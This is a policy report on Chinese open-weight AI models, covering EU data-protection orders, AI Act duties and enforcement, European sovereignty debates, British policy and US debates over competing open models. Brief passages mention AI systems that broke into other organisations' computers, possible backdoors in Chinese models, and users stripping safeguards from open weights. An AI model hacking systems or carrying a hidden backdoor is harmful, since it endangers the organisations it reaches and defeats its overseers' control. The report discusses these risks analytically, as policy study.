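Italy acted first. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante had asked what data the app collected and where the data went, and DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The Garante based its order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

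The order doesn't apply to the weights, since DeepSeek receives no data from a company that runs its own copy of the model. That company must itself obey the GDPR, as it would with any other model.

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, objected to the DeepSeek app because it sent users' data to China without the protection the GDPR requires. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to fix this or withdraw the app from German stores. It did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to examine her report promptly but could decide whether to remove the app.

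In July 2025, the Czech government barred state bodies from using DeepSeek's products, after the national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, warned about DeepSeek's handling of data and the Chinese state's power over the company. The ban is the closest European counterpart to the American DeepSeek order, because it covers the company's products in general. But NÚKIB made an exception for open DeepSeek models that an organisation can inspect and run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. The American order, by contrast, also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek.

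### What the AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines in July 2025 under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ operations. All the leading Chinese models are well above that threshold. Publishing weights on a site such as Hugging Face counts as putting the model on the European market, so a developer can be covered without having a European office.

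Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, list four basic duties for the developer:

- keep technical documentation of the model
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting website owners' refusal to have their content mined for data
- publish a summary of the training data, on a template from the Commission's AI Office

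Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. Those outside the EU are also exempt from appointing a representative there.

A developer gets this relief only if its licence is open enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires certain users to negotiate separate terms. DeepSeek's licence for R1 would qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably would not, because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement, and MiniMax's licence for M2.7 would fail more clearly. The stricter licences that some Chinese developers adopted in 2026 have therefore probably increased their regulatory obligations in Europe.

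None of the relief applies to models with "systemic risk" (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test them, report serious incidents, and reduce risks such as hacking and loss of human control.

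Multiplying the parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six, gives a rough estimate of the operations. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. V4 Pro uses 49 billion, according to Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (2026), so it would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Because the mixture-of-experts design saves so much computation, a Chinese model could be very good at hacking and still fall below the threshold, in which case it would be covered only if the Commission designated it.

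Some of the extra duties also suit open models poorly. The Act requires developers to protect the most capable models against theft, which makes little sense once anyone can download them. Developers must also keep reducing a model's risks after release, which is hard to do for copies that other people run, so testing before publication matters most.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A later amending law, the AI Omnibus, did not change either date, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The amending law postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are old enough to qualify for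 this later deadline, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are not.

### Who answers for a modified Chinese model?

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and for products built on them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a company which makes both has both sets of duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that only builds the product also takes on duties for the model if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The table applies these rules to a software company in Munich.

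| What the Munich company does | Who answers for the model |
|---|---|
| Runs Qwen unchanged in a customer-service chatbot | Alibaba |
| Fine-tunes Qwen on a few thousand support records | Alibaba |
| Retrains Qwen with more than a third of the original computing | The Munich company, but only for its own changes |
| Builds a product on a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU | The Munich company |

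In all four cases the company is responsible for the chatbot itself. Since August 2026, for example, it has had to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine, even if the chatbot runs on an open model.

Few European companies will use enough computing to cross the one-third threshold when they modify a large model. For DeepSeek's V3, that would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning. Anysphere crossed the threshold with Composer 2, because its own training used about three times as much computing as training the Kimi base model did. If Anysphere offers Composer 2 in the EU, it has to document its own training, while Moonshot remains responsible for the base model.

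Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 is a real example of the last case in the table. Its licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). A European company that built a product on the model anyway would have no licence and would also take on the developer's duties. Tencent has since dropped such limits for its Hy3 language model, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*.

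For most companies, the practical difficulty is a lack of information. If the Munich company builds a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool will have to meet the high-risk rules starting in December 2027. Alibaba doesn't have to help the company understand an openly licensed Qwen model, so the company may have to do much of the testing itself.

### Do Chinese developers comply?

Most Chinese developers seem not to publish the required training-data summary, which is the easiest duty for outsiders to check. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries when enforcement began and found 39, only one of them from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies that had recently released models without one. The lab admits that the summaries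 were very hard to find, so it may have missed some. It also found no summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it gave the published summaries an average grade of C for transparency.

Chinese developers have also stayed out of the EU's voluntary codes. None was among the more than 25 companies that first signed the code of practice for general-purpose models in August 2025, according to TechInformed. A year later, about 190 organisations had signed a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. Zhang Ying (2026) reports in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* that Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among them. A company can comply without signing, so not signing is weaker evidence than the missing summaries.

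Mojica-Hanke and her colleagues searched more than four million model, dataset and application pages on Hugging Face, along with a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, and found just over 1,500 that mentioned the Act. Most of the compliance statements were about who was responsible, with little on how anyone had complied. The study covered only English text, so its findings are less informative about Chinese developers than about the site as a whole.

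The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the EU had asked more than 30 companies how they follow copyright rules. She did not name them, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests went to developers that had not published the summary or had ignored informal questions. Several Chinese companies fit that description. In a later round of questions, about AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers, the companies named were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

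If a developer refuses to cooperate, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, demand access to the model for testing, or order it to withdraw the model from the market. The evaluation unit in the Commission's AI Office had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

A withdrawal order would also not remove weights that European companies had already downloaded. The threat of a fine should work better on Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, than on a company that earns little there. But even DeepSeek has negotiated with a European regulator. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed an investigation into DeepSeek after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot's answers can be wrong.

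### High-risk suppliers and public contracts

The EU has no equivalent of the American order that removes DeepSeek from government systems, but a Commission proposal of January 2026 could lead to one. It would revise the Cybersecurity Act to let the EU label suppliers from certain countries as high-risk and restrict their technology in critical sectors such as energy and transport. The proposal's most immediate target is mobile network equipment from companies such as Huawei. Its rules on components could extend to software, and so perhaps to an AI model that Alibaba supplies to a power company. It is much less clear that they would cover Qwen weights that a European engineer had downloaded and altered, since Alibaba would not be supplying anything to the power company.

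Public bodies already have some freedom to reject Chinese bidders. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 and 2025 that companies from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU have no right to equal treatment in public tenders, and China has no such agreement. A ministry could therefore reject a bid from Alibaba's cloud business. A German company could still win the contract with a product built on Qwen, unless the ministry's conditions excluded Chinese models.

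The European Commission is studying Chinese open-weight models before deciding how far Europe can rely on them. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the models on its own secure computers, as part of a study that also covers American and European systems. The Commission has no plans to use the Chinese models in its daily work. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also testing "a couple" of them, and the two bodies are building a platform where banks, hospitals and energy companies can try AI tools on mock networks. One official told Politico that safety and security are not the research centre's main focus, so its study may not answer the questions about hijacking and backdoors.

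### The sovereignty argument

European supporters of open weights often begin their argument with Europe's dependence on the United States. Europe buys most of its advanced AI from a few American companies, which can raise prices or withdraw services and must obey the US government. A company with its own copy of a model can keep running it whatever the US government decides.

This worry was fairly theoretical until 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide because of a US export order. The Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", and said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", as quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron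 of France warned Donald Trump and the heads of American AI companies that Washington's ability to cut off access overnight would hurt the companies as well as their European customers.

Washington soon relented, but the episode had deeply affected European companies' thinking, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Zhang Ying. Alicia García Herrero of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, wrote in August that adopting Chinese open models was more attractive for Europe than ever. In an article discussed by Lingua Sinica, the German AI expert Jürgen Seitz proposed that Europe use them temporarily while it develops its own.

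The June order is a strong reason to keep a copy of a capable model, but a weaker reason to choose a Chinese one, because a company that had downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss or a Mistral model would have been just as safe. Chinese models are attractive mainly because they are better or cheaper than other downloadable models, but they leave Europe dependent on somebody else's decision to publish the next version. In September Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI at a BRICS summit while his government was considering limits on China's own models (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS*). A European company that runs Qwen also usually does so on American chips, often in an American company's data centre, so using Qwen removes only one of several ways the US government could interfere.

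In *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues that Europe's choice of partner will settle basic questions about its security and that relying on China could prove dangerous in the medium term. He accepts that Chinese models are cheap, nearly as powerful as American ones and seem to protect against being cut off. He does not object to openness itself, so a European open model would address his concerns.

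Others worry about what the models tell Europeans. Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned in its 2026 annual report that DeepSeek hides important facts from users and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers. The tests described earlier give this warning mixed support, because the slant varied so much with the language of the question. Researchers have published little about the models' answers in Estonian, Czech or most other European languages.

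### Ecosia, Mistral and the European alternative

The German search engine Ecosia shows how quickly quality and price can outweigh these arguments. In May 2026 it replaced OpenAI with the French company Mistral, Europe's leading model developer. By October it had dropped Mistral for a group of open-weight models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026). It gets them through Melious, a European AI platform, so it doesn't have to deal with the Chinese developers.

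Christian Kroll, Ecosia's founder and chief executive, told Politico that Mistral's models were a year behind and that its servers were often overloaded. Ecosia's move to Chinese open-source models halved its costs and improved performance. According to 杨 (2026), in *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型*, Kroll also questioned whether a company that depends on international investors is really sovereign. He thinks Europe missed the first phase of AI and that free Chinese models now save it from spending billions on training its own.

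Other companies have made similar choices. Zhang Ying reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek's V3, and that Siemens is building Qwen into its product-design software in partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. That partnership makes Siemens more dependent on Alibaba than Ecosia is.

These cases don't show how common Chinese models are. GreenPT, an AI vendor, examined 514 German AI companies. Of the 221 that disclosed which models they used, about 53% depended on American ones. Companies that use Chinese models may be less willing to disclose it, but the figure suggests that German AI companies still rely more on American suppliers than on Chinese ones.

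Mistral has the money to keep competing. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by South Korea's Samsung, valuing it at more than €21 billion, according to Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*. In early October it released Large 4, a trillion-parameter open-weight model that it described as the strongest built outside China. Ecosia's switch became public the same week, so Kroll's complaint was probably about Mistral's earlier models.

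Winning government customers has been harder. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to build AI for public administration. Germany has since pulled out, Gerke reports in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch*. Global Times, citing the German newspaper Die Welt, reports that a government spokesperson said Berlin had no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would continue on their own. The government gave no reason. One possibility raised in the press is competition from Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that has merged with Canada's Cohere and also sells to public bodies.

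Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thinks Europe must keep building frontier models. In an October essay called "Build or surrender", he compared the situation to the internet, where Europe built applications on other people's platforms. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, broadly agrees. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen leans towards putting AI to use instead, and Max Junestrand of the Swedish legal software company Legora considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic.

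Mensch and Junestrand, whose company builds on models it buys, both have an obvious interest in the answer. *Mistral-Chef* (Löw, 2026) reports that Mensch has also warned that European companies could lose access to the best American models if governments come to treat AI as a weapon of war. After June, that warning is hard to dismiss. But the same risk would make free Chinese weights more tempting to companies that can't wait for Mistral to catch up.

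### Britain

The British government has relied on warnings and departmental rules. According to Claims Journal (2025), officials privately asked businesses in early 2025 to be careful about what they shared with DeepSeek and other Chinese apps, because the Chinese state might gain access to it. The Department for Work and Pensions later allowed its staff to use AI tools but told them not to access DeepSeek on its devices, as Civil Service World's *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* reports.

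Ministers have been more positive about open models. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked how the growth of open-source Chinese AI would affect Britain. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the AI minister promised to keep monitoring developments and praised open-sourcing because it "decentralises control" and lets more developers experiment. That is the clearest official statement on the subject, but it may no longer reflect government policy. Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved AI policy into his own office in July 2026, and Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* describes Britain's direction as less defined than that of the EU or the United States.

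British departments already treat self-hosting as a way to use AI on sensitive material. In *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade explained how to run powerful models securely on its own systems for work such as analysing trade agreements and consultation responses. The trade website Compare the Cloud interprets the National Cyber Security Centre's advice as depending on where a model processes data, not on who made it, but this interpretation doesn't cover faults in the weights themselves. The government's AI Security Institute tests Chinese models for hacking ability, but those tests don't show whether a model is safe for a hospital to use.

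The June withdrawal also changed the British debate. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), a University of Surrey white paper, argues that it should make Britain rethink its use of foreign AI in critical infrastructure, because network defenders increasingly need the best models and Washington can now take those models away. The paper describes sovereign control as a complex problem. Washington couldn't withdraw Chinese open-weight models, but they would solve only part of the problem because they trail the best closed models by several months.

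## Would competing open models work better than restrictions?

For most private companies, competition would probably work better than restrictions. A good American open model would give them a reason to leave Chinese ones without raising their costs, and it could win customers abroad, where an American ban would not apply. But the best American open models still trail the best Chinese ones, and it is unclear who will keep paying to train models that anyone can use for free. Competition also would not stop criminals, who can use American weights as easily as Chinese ones.

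### The case for competition

Ecosia dropped Mistral because Chinese models were cheaper and better, and American companies give similar reasons for using them. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Coinbase and Shopify have also adopted Chinese models to cut costs. A ban would not make the alternatives cheaper or better. If an American open model did the same work for the same price, a ban would cost these companies little, but it would also be much less necessary.

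However, a substitute has to be good enough to justify the work of switching. DoorDash would be unlikely to spend six months replacing an embedded model with one that was no better. Competition should therefore work faster for new projects than for existing products.

Some supporters of competing open models give reasons other than price. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that the next phase of AI will depend partly on who supplies the best platform for building models, and that start-ups and researchers will mostly build on open tools. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. The evidence that a popular open model gives its country lasting influence is still weak, so the argument from price is stronger.

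### The campaign of July 2026

Technology companies argued loudly for open models in July, when the administration seemed close to punishing Chinese developers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share the industry letter of 24 July. About 25 companies signed it at first. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which gives the full text. DoorDash signed, although the House committees had just asked it to explain its use of Chinese models.

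The letter's signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it to defend American open models without taking a position on Chinese ones.

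Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, even though they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). More than 30 companies also formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to defend access to open models, according to Kelley's *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (2026).

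MacCarthy partly credits this campaign, led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, for the White House's decision to leave open models out of its safety review.

### What Washington has offered

The White House wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It left developers free to decide whether to publish their weights and promised them a supportive environment. The plan proposed to help start-ups and academics get computing power without long contracts, build up a national programme that gives researchers access to computers and data, and encourage small businesses to use open models. It did not propose paying a company to train a large open model.

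The House committees want to go further. The first heading in their recommendations is "Build the American Alternative". According to The Jerusalem Post, the chairmen asked the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers and to direct agencies to use their products, which the chairmen think would also make private companies more confident in those products.

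Federal purchasing would do little for developers if agencies simply downloaded the models. An agency that ran Nvidia's free weights on its own servers would pay Nvidia nothing. To support a developer, the government would have to buy something else from it, such as technical support, a customised version or the promise of a new release. The government's contract terms could also keep agencies from using open models. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that a draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

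The most specific target comes from the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which Nathan Lambert started as the American DeepSeek Project and relaunched under the new name in August 2025. It recommends that the United States maintain several laboratories that train open models, each with at least 10,000 leading chips. According to the project, China already had at least five laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one.

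Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 such chips would cost at least $100 million, according to a press report excerpted by Slashdot. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year, and supplying five laboratories would cost nearly $900 million. That is less than a fifth of the $5 billion Congress set aside to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the expense would recur every year, and the figure excludes salaries, data and failed experiments.

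The largest public commitment so far is much smaller, at $152 million. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia jointly awarded it to Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for science, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*. The money supports research that anyone can inspect and repeat, but it would not fund a rival to Kimi K3 for long.

### How good are the American models?

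American companies have released more open models since the summer of 2025, when OpenAI published gpt-oss. Nvidia followed with its Nemotron 3 family, and Meta with Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for a personal device. The start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that several Western companies published open models within a week in early October. One was Beam, the first open-weight model from the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection. Reflection intended it to compete with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 by then.

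The research company Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into a single index, which gives two useful comparisons:

| Chinese open model | American model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6: 53.9 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (open): 47.7 | Chinese model 6.2 points ahead |
| Kimi K3: 57.1 | Claude Fable 5 (closed): 59.9 | Chinese model 2.8 points behind |

The first pair comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* and the second from *Kimi* (2026), an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing. The two sources may use different versions of the index, so only the differences within each row are reliable. By this measure, the best Chinese open model in July was closer to the best closed American model than Nvidia's largest open model was to Kimi K2.6.

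Some observers think such scores overstate Kimi K3's abilities. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. He also expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert estimated the gap at three to five months. He called Inkling strong but "not in the same class" as K3.

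American and Chinese open models differ less in price than they seem to, because the most striking comparisons are between Chinese open models and American closed ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host public weights, and that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In 2025 the hosting company Together AI charged about $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek charges $0.14 and $0.28 for its newer V4 Flash. An American open model can therefore be cheap, but it also has to be good enough for the job.

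American developers now have a licensing advantage over some of their Chinese rivals. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra under OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation maintains. A large cloud company can host either model without negotiating, but needs Moonshot's agreement to sell access to Kimi K3.

The comparison may soon change again. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027 and said it would generate tokens five times faster and reach frontier accuracy on agentic tasks. No one outside Nvidia and its partners can test those claims yet.

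### Who pays for a free model?

Training a model requires a large upfront investment, and a developer that gives the weights away can't recover it by charging for copies. Wing estimates that closed developers keep more than 80% of their API revenue after paying to run the models, while companies that host open models keep 40–45%. Suppose it costs $20 to run a model for a customer. A closed developer with an 80% margin charges $100, which leaves $80 for research, training and profit. A host with a margin of 42.5% charges about $35 and keeps $15, and the model's developer may get none of that. The customer saves $65, but the money to train the next model has to come from someone else.

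Chinese developers cover the difference with investors' money, state support, cloud sales and, increasingly, licence fees from companies that host their models. Publishing weights can also make up for a shortage of computers. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could serve the customers it lacked the capacity for.

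Chinese laboratories probably have lower costs too. Moonshot reports that design and training changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability. Lambert adds that Chinese laboratories spend much of their effort catching up, which costs less than finding the next advance.

Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to fund open models in the United States, because it sells more chips if free models lead more companies to run AI. Cloud companies gain in a similar way, since they can rent out computers to run any model. OpenAI can give away a smaller model and charge for its best ones. Reflection and Thinking Machines have no chip or cloud business, so they need to sell services around their models. Reflection's chief executive told customers that the only way to own intelligence is "if it's open". That pitch should appeal to a bank that wants control,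 but the bank may not pay for a model it can download.

A company that supports open models because they serve its other interests may pull back when those interests change, as Meta did after Llama 4. The Manhattan Institute considers this unreliability a large part of China's advantage. American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a business that builds on one can't be sure there will be another.

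The institute proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law if they promise to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The laboratories want this protection because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and they want to work together against threats such as distillation. The proposal would cost taxpayers little, but the government would have to define "capable". Nobody would leave Qwen for models that were too old, and the laboratories might refuse the offer if they had to release models so new that they would lose the sales that pay for their research.

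### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, thinks free weights threaten that research. In July 2026, after Kimi K3's launch, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI's progress. By then he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which would benefit from weaker competition from open models. But OpenAI signed the industry letter a few days later.

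Ball argues that a free model nearly as good as the best closed one limits what closed developers can charge. This leaves them less profit to spend on new models, and investors provide less money because they expect lower profits. He warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure because private companies could no longer profit from it.

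Lambert, who has built open models and whose newsletter also signed the letter, agrees with Ball that open models reduce closed laboratories' profits and will slow their most ambitious work. But he considers that a benefit, because it gives society more time to deal with new dangers and reduces the power held by a few companies. Cheap models also spread AI through the economy faster, even if the frontier advances more slowly. Whether Ball's point counts against open models therefore depends partly on whether one wants the frontier to advance as fast as possible.

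*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) rejects more of the argument. Stout points out that free software did not lead to state ownership. Linux, a free operating system, became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from the products around it. He also finds Ball's position contradictory, because customers who value frontier models will pay for them despite free substitutes, and if customers won't pay, the models aren't worth the price.

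That reply ignores how long the lead lasts. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month until an equally good open model appears. With a nine-month lead, it earns $1.35 billion. With a four-month lead, it earns $600 million and its investors lose $400 million, even though customers valued it just as much while it was ahead. The comparison with Linux is also imperfect, because thousands of programmers can improve an operating system piece by piece, while a new base model needs one large investment. Ball is probably right that a shorter lead discourages some spending, but the size of the effect is unknown. Lambert doubts it is large enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

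Stout thinks the better complaint against China is dumping, selling abroad below cost and harming another country's industry. But a company that sells at a loss usually needs a way to raise prices later, and he finds it hard to see how a developer of free models would do that. Moonshot's licence for K3 and Alibaba's closed models may be two ways, but they work only if rivals don't offer something as good for free.

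State support also helps Chinese developers less with running models than with training them. An American host pays the same for electricity whether it runs Kimi or a similar American model. If Washington wanted to offset Chinese subsidies, helping with training costs would therefore make the most sense.

### American weights can be misused too

Criminals could misuse a powerful American open model just as they can misuse GLM-5.3. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave their development to China. Since users can remove safeguards, these models would have to be safe mainly because they lack dangerous capabilities.

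Developers can leave some dangerous material, such as detailed work on biological viruses, out of the training data. Hacking skills are harder to exclude, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has learned much of what an attacker needs, and programming is one of the main things businesses want from a model.

However, a model doesn't have to be the best at hacking to replace most of the Chinese models used in business. Airbnb, for example, needs a model that can answer guests and summarise support calls. A public programme could aim for that level and withhold any model that would add much to what attackers already have. Lambert, one of the strongest supporters of open models, also thinks it is safest for the most capable models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear.

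### Can Washington do both?

The House committees support both competition and restriction. In their July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen wrote that the government should scrutinise companies' reliance on Chinese models, strengthen American alternatives and apply "appropriately tailored safeguards" to sensitive uses. The open-source bill that advanced in September is milder and relies on warnings instead of limits. In November, the administration was considering a disclosure rule meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without a ban that might anger Beijing or industry.

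Restrictions and competing open models can complement each other. If federal contractors could not use Chinese models for government work, American developers would have reliable customers, which might persuade investors to fund training. Competition on price does not rule out a backdoor in a Chinese model, so limits in the most sensitive systems could still be useful.

A broad ban would be less compatible with a strategy of competing, because it would protect American developers from rivals that now force them to improve. Foreign companies could still choose Chinese models, so American developers would still have to compete on quality and price abroad.

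Badly written restrictions could even exclude the American alternative. The DeepSeek order, on its broadest reading, might already cover some of Nvidia's models, which are the kind of American product the committees want agencies to use. A rule covering only models with Chinese weights would avoid this.
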